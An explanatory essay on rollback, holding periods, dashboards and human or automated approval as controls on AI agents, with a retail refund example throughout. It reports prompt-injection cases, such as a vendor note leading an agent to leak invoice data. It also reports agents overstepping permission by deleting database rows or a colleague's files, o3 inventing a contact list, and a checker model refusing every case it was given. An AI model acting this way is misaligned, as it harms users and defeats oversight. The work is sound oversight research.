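An automatic stop compares a measurement with a threshold. In AWS's release procedure, the same alarm alerts an engineer and switches the service back to its previous version, often before the engineer has started working on the problem. *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, recommends an automatic return to the last stable version for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and leaves other failures to human judgment. Both approaches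 only restore an earlier version of the software, so neither recovers refunds already paid.

What the alarm measures matters most. The example alarm in Liguori's article covers failed requests, slow responses, error messages and the load on processors, memory and disks. A wrong refund affects none of these, so the retailer needs an alarm based on evidence of wrong decisions, such as errors that reviewers find in a sample of decisions.

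It also has to choose a threshold. Suppose 1% of refunds are normally wrong, a trial covers 125 refunds, and reviewers recognize every error at once. The chances that the program stops the trial are:

| Stop after | Harmless rule (1% wrong) | Rule that doubles errors (2%) | Faulty rule (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 13% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| 6 errors | 0.2% | 4% | nearly 100% |

Both thresholds catch the faulty rule. The stricter one also stops about one harmless rule in eight, while the looser one almost never catches a rule that doubles the errors. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* suggests starting from the agent's current performance and tightening the thresholds as its record improves. Google warns that operators may start to ignore the checks or switch them off if there are too many false alarms.

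A trigger can also fire by mistake if it counts errors from before the trial. Google gives the example of a 30-minute trial that uses the number of errors in the past hour. If an unrelated fault causes errors shortly before the trial begins, they are still in the hourly count, and the program attributes them to the new version. Measuring over a period no longer than the trial prevents this.

An automatic stop can itself cause damage if it misfires, as one did at AWS in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an earlier failure had delayed the network settings of newly started machines in northern Virginia. An automated health check tested machines before those settings arrived, so it failed some that were in good condition. The results alternated between pass and fail, which overloaded the checking system, and an automatic response then took working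 capacity out of service. Engineers switched that response off at 9:36 in the morning, nearly three hours after monitoring had detected the problem, which ended the connection errors. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the response can remove.

Automation meant to improve safety can introduce faults. Cloudflare traced an outage on February 20, 2026 to software that automated the removal of customers' address ranges. The company had written the software to replace a risky manual procedure, as part of the safety program that followed its 2025 outages.

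Designers also have to decide what happens to cases that arrive after a stop. Cloudflare's first choice is to keep using the last settings known to work. If that is impossible, its systems either let traffic through with fewer functions or block it, whichever does less harm. The retailer could go back to last month's refund rule or put new requests in a queue for clerks. Paying every request would be expensive, and refusing every request would deny refunds to customers who are owed them.

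### Holding periods and Cordon

A holding period, such as a 24-hour hold on refunds, delays the external effect of a decision the system has already made. The hold can be as short as a few seconds if a program does the checking.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a program of this kind for AI agents. It holds all of an agent's effects until it has checked the task as a whole:

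1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it has any effect.
2. It applies changes to local files in a separate copy. The agent sees the changes, but nobody else does.
3. It puts messages and other outward actions in an "effect outbox", along with a record of the earlier results that each one draws on.
4. It checks the proposed changes and actions together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy.
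5. If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the actions. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the actions.

Checking the whole task matters because each step can look harmless by itself. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and messaging the team are both normal, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

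The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modeled on existing defenses prevented 14 of these actions, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, a cleanup command tried to delete many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work. Cordon counted the proposed deletions and, because they exceeded a threshold, discarded them before any file was lost. An ordinary volume cap would have stopped the command only after it had deleted some of the files.

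The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers built both the 45 tasks, which combine nine types of existing defense with five types of risk that Cordon's rules are meant to catch, and the versions of the rival defenses. The result shows that checking a whole task can expose violations that narrower checks miss, but not how often Cordon would stop harm in ordinary use.

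Cordon slowed tasks moderately. The average task took 25.6 seconds without it and 31.4 seconds when the researchers approved every action that needed approval. When they rejected the risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. The retailer is unlikely to see that reduction, since nearly all its refunds are legitimate and would run to the end. On selections from two standard tests with ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% with and without it on the other), which suggests that it seldom blocks legitimate work.

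Cordon can't hold effects it can't detect, such as those of an unsupported plug-in, and it can't take back a message after releasing it. An agent can't finish a task under Cordon if it needs the reply to a message that is still in the outbox. When several agents work at once, the software also has to determine when a release is safe. *Atomix* (2026) waits until no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive.

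The more serious limitation for the retailer is that a hold helps only if the check uses evidence that the original decision lacked. When the flow pays a refund because a label was printed, the payment leaks no secret and stays within the agent's authority, so Cordon would probably release it after a few seconds. A two-day hold would work better, but it would delay refunds to every honest customer. The store could instead hold only refunds based solely on a printed label and pay the others immediately.

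As in a slow bulk reversal, a check made at the start of a long hold may be out of date by the end. An outdated check also set off the AWS outage of October 2025. A program confirmed that its plan for directing traffic was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually delayed. By the time it applied the plan, another program had installed a newer one, which the old plan overwrote. A cleanup process then deleted the old plan, which left a major database service without a network address. At the retailer, the flow might confirm on Monday that nobody has refunded an order and hold the payment until Wednesday. If a clerk refunds the customer by phone on Tuesday, the flow will refund the order again unless it repeats the check just before it sends the money.

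## What must the dashboard show, and who may use it?

A holding period or a cap gives an operator time, and the dashboard has to help the operator use it. Suppose the retailer's refund rule 14, which accepts a printed label as proof of return, took effect on Monday morning, and the payment service holds each refund for 24 hours. When an alert appears on the operator's dashboard late on Wednesday evening, Monday's and Tuesday's refunds have already gone out, but Wednesday's are still on hold.

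### From the alert to the last case

The alert shows that 105 of Monday's refunds still have no matching parcel, when the usual number is 5. The operator can open the full list from the alert. If the alert showed only a color or a risk score, the operator would first have to work out whether anything was wrong.

Next, the operator compares the 105 suspect refunds with the others to see how they differ. All 105 came from rule 14, but so did every correct refund since Monday, so the rule version alone doesn't distinguish them. However, 100 of the suspect refunds were based on a label alone, compared with about 9% of the others. Under rule 13, which ran until Sunday, the flow paid no refunds on that basis. An operator can find this in minutes if the dashboard can group decisions by any field in the decision record, including the rule version and the kind of evidence.

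The error rate determines whether the operator should search first or stop refunds first. If 1% of refunds are wrong, searching for half an hour lets about two more wrong payments ($83 in total) leave the hold, while stopping all refunds for that time would delay about 200 customers. If 20% are wrong, the same search would cost about $1,700, so the operator should stop all refunds before searching.

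The stop button therefore needs to let the operator choose what to stop, such as "refunds based on a label alone", and should show how many customers each choice would delay. It has to cover payments on hold as well as new decisions, or Wednesday's wrong refunds will still go out on Thursday.

With the flow stopped, the operator searches for every refund since Monday that rested on a label alone and has no warehouse scan. The search returns 1,400 refunds, because many honest customers' parcels are still in the post:

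| Day of refund | No scan yet | Actually wrong | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 100 | Sent |
| Tuesday | 400 | 100 | Sent |
| Wednesday | 900 | 100 | On hold |

The operator doesn't yet know which of Tuesday's and Wednesday's refunds are wrong. Reversing all 1,400 would deprive 1,100 honest customers of $44,000, more than three times the original error. The dashboard must therefore let the operator select which refunds to reverse. Monday's parcels are all overdue, so the operator can reverse those 100 refunds now. Tuesday's payments have already gone out, so the operator can wait another day for evidence on those 400.

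The dashboard should show how much time is left to reverse each effect and let the operator sort by it. Wednesday's 900 refunds are urgent because the first payments are about to leave the hold, but a list sorted oldest first would put them at the bottom. The operator extends the hold to two days and releases each refund when its parcel arrives. Up to 800 honest customers wait as much as a day longer, and the store keeps $4,000.

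Before reversing Monday's refunds, the operator runs a preview:

| Refunds | Finding | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | No obstacle | Charge the card, correct the stock count and points |
| 20 | A colleague has edited the account since Monday | Leave for a person |
| 4 | The card has expired | Send an invoice |
| All 100 | The customer has a confirmation e-mail that nobody can recall | Send a correction once the outcome of the charge is known |

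The warning about edited accounts protects later work. The e-mail needs its own mark because an operator might otherwise think "reversed" means the customer never heard about the refund.

The operator then reverses five refunds and checks the results. Picking five different kinds of case is better than picking at random, which would have only a 19% chance of including one of the four expired cards. The trial might show that the software calculates the loyalty points at Tuesday's doubled rate. Staff can easily correct five accounts by hand, but 76 would take much longer.

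A progress bar would show 100% once the software has gone through all 100 refunds, even though the work isn't finished. A useful report would list 70 recovered payments, 6 declined charges, 4 unpaid invoices and 20 accounts waiting for a person. The store has recovered $2,800 and is still missing $1,200. The refunds from Tuesday and Wednesday are also unresolved, so someone has to stay responsible for the case until Friday, when the last parcels are due.

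### Arranging the evidence for a reviewer

Operators and reviewers also have to understand individual cases, and a complete log can make that slow. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting an AI agent's request for approval. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step.

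The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and showed each of them one of the four screens. Every participant made 12 decisions, and in half the cases the proposed action broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
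| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The screen organized around the consequence shows the user's instructions word for word, the exact action, and its combined effect in one place, with links to the events behind it.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When the same information was rearranged, forbidden approvals fell from 39 of 120 to 29. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have had no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either screen.

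The experiment tested approval before an action, not reversal afterwards. An operator who reverses decisions can often see how they turned out, and has to select hundreds of cases instead of judging one at a time. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, but only 1% of the retailer's refunds are wrong, so the participants had more reason to be suspicious.

The design is still a sensible starting point for a refund screen. The screen could show the text of the store's policy, the amount refunded, and the fact that the store refunded a sweater with no warehouse scan, with links to the label and the warehouse log. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software also reports missing evidence as unknown, instead of treating it as safe or as a violation. If the warehouse scanner was out of order on Tuesday afternoon, a missing scan from that time isn't evidence of a wrong refund, and the screen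 should make that clear.

A summary can also mislead when the monitor behind it misses something. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. If the screen highlights only those 107, a reviewer may never look for the other 13, so the full log has to remain available.

Programmers who use coding agents want such logs but don't always read what the agents show them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 57.9% of those asked wanted lasting information or audit logs, while 42.1% said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. A log may therefore be most useful for searching after a problem appears. Salerno and colleagues also advise toolmakers to show, before an action, whether and how the user can undo it.

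Some developers ask, unprompted, for a way to undo their agents' changes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers what would make them give their agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 34 (19%) mentioned some way to limit or undo damage, such as rollback, checkpoints or sandboxes. One developer wanted assurance that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". Developers more often wanted agents that do the work correctly (66%), show what they are doing (35%) or stay within set limits (34%).

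The 19% probably understates how many developers would like an undo function, because the question was open-ended. The figure doesn't show that checkpoints would reduce harm. Many developers also don't yet keep the records that reversal requires, as only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed said they log or audit their agents' actions.

### Who may stop the flow and who may reverse decisions

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, and roll back actions. Without that authority, a reviewer could see a problem but be unable to act on it.

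A company can safely let more people stop a flow than reverse its decisions. If a clerk stops label-based refunds for half an hour by mistake, about 20 customers wait a little longer. If the clerk reverses all 1,400 decisions in the search results, the retailer harms 1,100 honest customers. The retailer could let any refund clerk stop the flow but only trained operators reverse decisions.

A large reversal should also need a second person's approval. The retailer might require this for reversals of more than 20 refunds or $1,000. The second person would see the list of cases, the preview and the results of the trial. This is a form of prior approval, but it is practical because one decision covers 100 refunds.

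The approval rule needs an exception for deadlines. If the second person is asleep at midnight, the operator should be able to extend a hold alone, since anyone with the authority can lift it in the morning.

The dashboard should distinguish "stop requested" from "stopped", because pressing the stop button doesn't guarantee that everything stops. It should show "stopped" only once the software has checked that no new actions are getting through. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that several security chiefs tested their emergency stops and found AI services that couldn't stop immediately, so staff had to isolate them in a series of steps. An agent may also have handed work to other agents, which can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal on to those agents and giving each one a time limit in case the signal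 fails.

A company also has to decide who may restart the flow. The Cloud Security Alliance advises settling in advance what evidence people need before they restore an AI system's autonomy. At the retailer, an engineer could run the corrected rule on this week's refunds without paying them out, and check that it refuses the 100 known to be wrong and accepts those with a warehouse scan.

### Keeping the agent away from the records

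The agent whose decisions are under review must not be able to change the decision records, the backups or the dashboard. It could do damage even without bad intentions. An agent asked to free up storage might delete the backups needed for a reversal, and one asked to clear a backlog might mark alerts as resolved.

A separate program should create the records by logging actions as they pass through, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does, capturing each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's own account. At most, the agent should be able to add a comment.

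Backups need separate permissions. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* argues that copies kept in the agent's account and under its roles are not enough as a last resort, because the agent needs broad authority to do useful work. Snowflake sells data services, but the argument is sound. If the agent can delete both the orders and their backups, one bad command could destroy them all.

Human operators also need limits, because a careless or dishonest employee could delete evidence. Rubrik describes several protections for the data behind Agent Rewind, including an audit trail that nobody can alter and "quorum authorization", which requires several people to agree. A tamper-proof log would still preserve any false entry the flow had written.

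People and programs also need separate logins. If the refund flow and the clerks share one, the dashboard can't distinguish the flow's changes from a clerk's later ones, and its warning about the 20 edited accounts becomes unreliable. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting identity, linked to a named person who is accountable for it.

Reid and colleagues also describe what can happen when nobody can tell where a record came from. In mid-2025, four AI agents were organizing an event and sharing files when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with a fitting name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues suggest labeling each shared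 file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

### Staffing and planted errors

A dashboard can flag more decisions than its staff can review. If a monitor flags 1,290 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 43 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts. With only two reviewers, the queue would grow every day.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, which can vary with the risk of the cases. If the workload exceeds that limit, the company should slow the flow of cases, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also list measurements that can reveal an overloaded team, including how long cases have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the system. If the average review time falls from two minutes to 20 seconds and reviewers stop finding errors, they may no longer be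 reading the cases.

The most direct measurement is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The company adds cases it knows to be wrong, without telling reviewers which ones. It can invent these cases or take them from its history, once someone with plenty of time has established the right answer. Comparing that answer with what reviewers say on a normal working day shows how much they miss under pressure.

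Suppose the retailer plants two wrong refunds a day among the 300 that staff review. After 20 working days, staff have caught 24 of the 40. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 74%. Planting 30 a day would give a more precise estimate sooner, but it would also raise the share of refunds that are wrong from 1% to about 10%, and reviewers who keep finding errors are likely to look harder than usual.

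Planted refunds must not pay out real money, and the software must exclude them from its error counts and bulk reversals. They also test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. If all the planted cases had been duplicate refunds, the retailer could not have learned anything about printed labels from a high catch rate in September.

Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that staff keep the skills they need to judge the rest. All of these recommendations are based on reasoning, and the framework contains no experiment measuring how much they reduce errors.

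### Rehearsing a reversal

Planted errors test only whether staff notice a problem, so the retailer also needs a drill to test whether they can repair it. It could copy its systems, fill the copy with invented customers, and add 300 wrong refunds along with later orders and account changes. An operator who hasn't seen the test would then have to find and reverse the errors. In a real incident, the company might never learn how many errors the operator missed, how many honest customers the reversal affected, or how many later orders and account changes it destroyed. In the drill, the designers can count all three because they know which refunds are wrong.

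Few companies seem to hold such drills. SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026) reports on interviews by the analyst firm theCUBE Research with 25 security and recovery specialists. Only four of their organizations had rehearsed an incident involving AI, even partially. Faye's *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (2026) reports that 11 of the 25 acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across systems.

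The sample is too small for a precise estimate. Even if it were random, four out of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 6% to 35%. A larger figure supports the same conclusion. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that ISACA, an association for specialists in IT auditing and security, found that 71% of organizations had run no exercises for AI incidents.

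The count of 11 organizations with acknowledged gaps may be too low, because a company that has never tried to reconstruct an agent's actions can easily overestimate its ability to do so. Faye also reports that 19 of the 25 organizations had agents in production, and that none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well companies recover when agents act alone, and it did not measure how any recovery turned out.

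### What commercial products can reverse

Demand for an undo function appears strong. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a finding by Rubrik's research unit that 88% of security leaders wanted a way to roll back an agent's actions. Rubrik sells such a product, so it has an interest in that result.

Of the products on sale, Rubrik's Agent Rewind has the clearest list of what it can reverse. Rubrik's launch announcement (2025) lists files, databases, configurations and code repositories. According to the product page, a customer can reverse an agent's specific changes without undoing valid ones elsewhere. At the retailer, this might cover the stock count and the loyalty points, but the list doesn't include payments or e-mails. A company representative told Virtualization & Cloud Review that ordinary monitoring tools are like a security camera that records a break-in but can't restore the stolen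 goods. Restoring the database has the same limitation with refunds, because it can't recover money that has already been paid.

The 2026 descriptions of Cohesity's Agent Resilience are broader. Cohesity's *New Capabilities for Protecting the Agentic Enterprise* promises visibility, protection and recovery for groups of agents. TechIntelPro's *Cohesity and ServiceNow Partner to Deliver Real-Time Recovery for Enterprise AI Agents* says that companies must not only disable a faulty agent but also restore it and the systems it works on to a trusted state. This would recover data and software, but it wouldn't return the retailer's money either. Restoring a system to an earlier point in time could also erase later orders, unless the customer can restore individual changes.

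Commvault's *Continuous Recovery & Cyber Resilience* lists a competing product, AgentRecover, with the description "Recovery from rogue agent actions". That could mean anything from restoring a deleted file to reversing a wrong payment, so a buyer would have to ask which actions the product covers. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* argues that recovery means restoring what should be true now, without erasing legitimate work done since.

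Rubrik's announcement and product page describe features but give no success rate, recovery time or count of later changes lost. The descriptions from Cohesity and Commvault contain no test results either. Rubrik also warns in the announcement that features it hasn't yet released may arrive late or never. Before relying on any of these products, the retailer should try it in a drill that includes edited accounts, expired cards and messages that customers have already read.

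## Is approval before each decision safer?

The best argument for prior approval is that some harms are irreversible, and only a control that acts beforehand can prevent them. For example, once a stranger has read a customer's address, no recovery product can undo the disclosure. If the retailer's agent drafts an e-mail that would disclose an address, a clerk who reads the draft can stop it, while an operator at a dashboard learns of the mistake only after the e-mail has been sent.

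Approval also establishes who is responsible before a decision takes effect. A clerk who approves a refund is on record as having approved it, and could have refused or asked for another document. With a rollback dashboard, a wrong refund may go unreviewed until somebody complains. The company then has to work out whether the person who wrote the rule, the operator or the manager who started the flow is responsible.

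Both arguments assume that the person really examines the decision. If the clerk clicks "accept" without reading, the approval prevents no errors and makes the clerk answerable for one they barely saw. The clerk also needs to be free to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, which would rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on closing requests quickly.

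### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions. In this mode, an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks risky actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

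Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the software stopped alone.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A clerk who approves one refund a minute reaches 50 prompts within the first hour.

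These figures have several limitations. The testers had nothing at stake, so a programmer guarding a real database might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous prompt appeared. If hasty testers reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects their haste rather than fatigue.

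The gap between 14% and 89% is still too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, at least for plainly dangerous commands. But 14% isn't a general measure of human review, since people in Hossain and colleagues' much shorter test refused 45% to 76% of forbidden actions.

### What users approve in practice

Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Some of them probably just want a different plan, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the difference suggests that people read more closely when they face one substantial question instead of a long series of small ones.

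Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue or time pressure. If a clerk at the retailer has accepted 400 refunds based on printed labels, the software shouldn't infer that the clerk considers a label good evidence. They also want tools to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. A clerk who refuses one label-based refund could then say whether the flow should stop accepting labels.

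Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, which overlap slightly with the 80, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Every report involved damage, so these counts don't measure how often approval prevents it.

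Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be working on riskier systems. A model also graded the sessions, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

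### Can software approve instead?

Automated review happens before the decision, as human approval does, and can handle 10,000 refunds a day. Its results outside Anthropic's experiment have been mixed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

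Permission was also the difficult part in an independent test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products on maintenance tasks, often with vague instructions. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose files it may delete. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

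| Product | Unauthorized actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers had little chance of catching most of the 143 unauthorized actions, because 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one statement saying which files, services or jobs the agent was allowed to touch, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 new runs that included the statement.

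Using a stronger model did not remove the need for a clear rule. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge any of the 197 cases that reached the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the actions in Yang and colleagues' study would have been fine if the files had belonged to the user. Software seems good at recognizing danger but poor at guessing unwritten permissions, where a person who knows the business has an advantage. The retailer's label problem also came from a missing rule. The store's policy didn't define "returned" as scanned at the warehouse, so neither a checker nor a new clerk could have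 enforced that definition.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and describes an attack that a checker might miss, in which a project's instructions for running its tests include installing a malicious package first. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm.

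The checker could also find out what a command does by running it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there, with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes and what connections it attempts.
3. An AI model compares these effects with the user's request.
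4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the software restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

This helps with commands such as "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. On 102 tasks that Wu and colleagues built themselves, with the harm hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked one of 102 harmless versions of those tasks.

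Caper combines approval with rollback, and within the workspace it gets the benefits of both. It can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, so the network stays off. A trial run also shows what an action does, but not whether it is justified. At the retailer, a trial run would add no information, because everyone already knows that $40 is about to go to a customer.

### Standing rules that still ask

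People could also decide in advance by writing rules for whole categories of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which included reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the task.

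One group had to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model sorted the actions in advance, allowing some and passing the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
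|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, then the person | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap to automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

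The rules had little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when asked later, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked. The group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Some of that difference may be selection, since participants who had already chosen "never" for an action weren't asked about it. The experiment can't explain the rest. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control didn't indicate how much they had blocked.

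Not every approval in this study was a mistake. A traveler may be glad to have $12 insurance that nobody asked for, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The simulation also had no real consequences. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after the random assignment ended, but without them the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points.

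The automated review in this study was better at spotting unrequested actions than its result suggests. The model referred all seven to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required.

For the retailer, "ask a clerk about refunds without a warehouse scan" is a weaker rule than it looks because it only creates a queue, whereas "never pay without a scan" decides those cases outright. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a middle course of acting after a short countdown and letting the user cancel the action or undo it later.

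### Asking less often

If people review badly when they get too many approval requests, a company could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested part of this idea by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent and counting where different gates (programs that pause an action for approval) would have paused it. Their own gate pauses every action rated compensable (R2) or higher. Once the agent has read data, the gate also treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

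| Gate | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions paused |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Asks about every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Asks according to reversibility | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Same, but treats visiting a web page as harmless | 1,891 | 18 of 29 |

The gate based on reversibility paused 11 more attacks, but it didn't reduce the number of approval requests. All 11 pauses depended on the assumption that an agent can leak data by visiting a web page. Saving copies of files so that the agent could edit them without asking removed only one request from the harmless runs, because few of the recorded actions were edits to private files.

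Waghmare and Sufi selected the 29 attacks from 47 successful ones because they couldn't tie the other 18 to a specific action. The runs also all used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is long out of date. Most importantly, reviewers can still approve an action after it is paused. If they refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about four of the 29 attacks.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how asking for approval less often could make a system safer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the software sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the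 actions.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against software that asked for approval of most routine actions, and never against software that asked for approval of a quarter of them.

These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. As a rough estimate for the retailer, even with a capacity of 50, a clerk who reviewed 480 refunds a day would catch only about 32% of the wrong ones on average.

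Turan excludes decisions whose correctness eventually becomes known, such as those about suspected bank fraud. For these, a company can measure how well its people and its software do, and use whichever is better. Most of the retailer's refunds are decisions of this kind, because the warehouse log shows within days who was right.

### The expected cost of each control

A simple model shows when approval is worth its price. All of its inputs are invented:

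| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of decisions that are wrong | 1% |
| *L* | Loss from one wrong decision | $40 |
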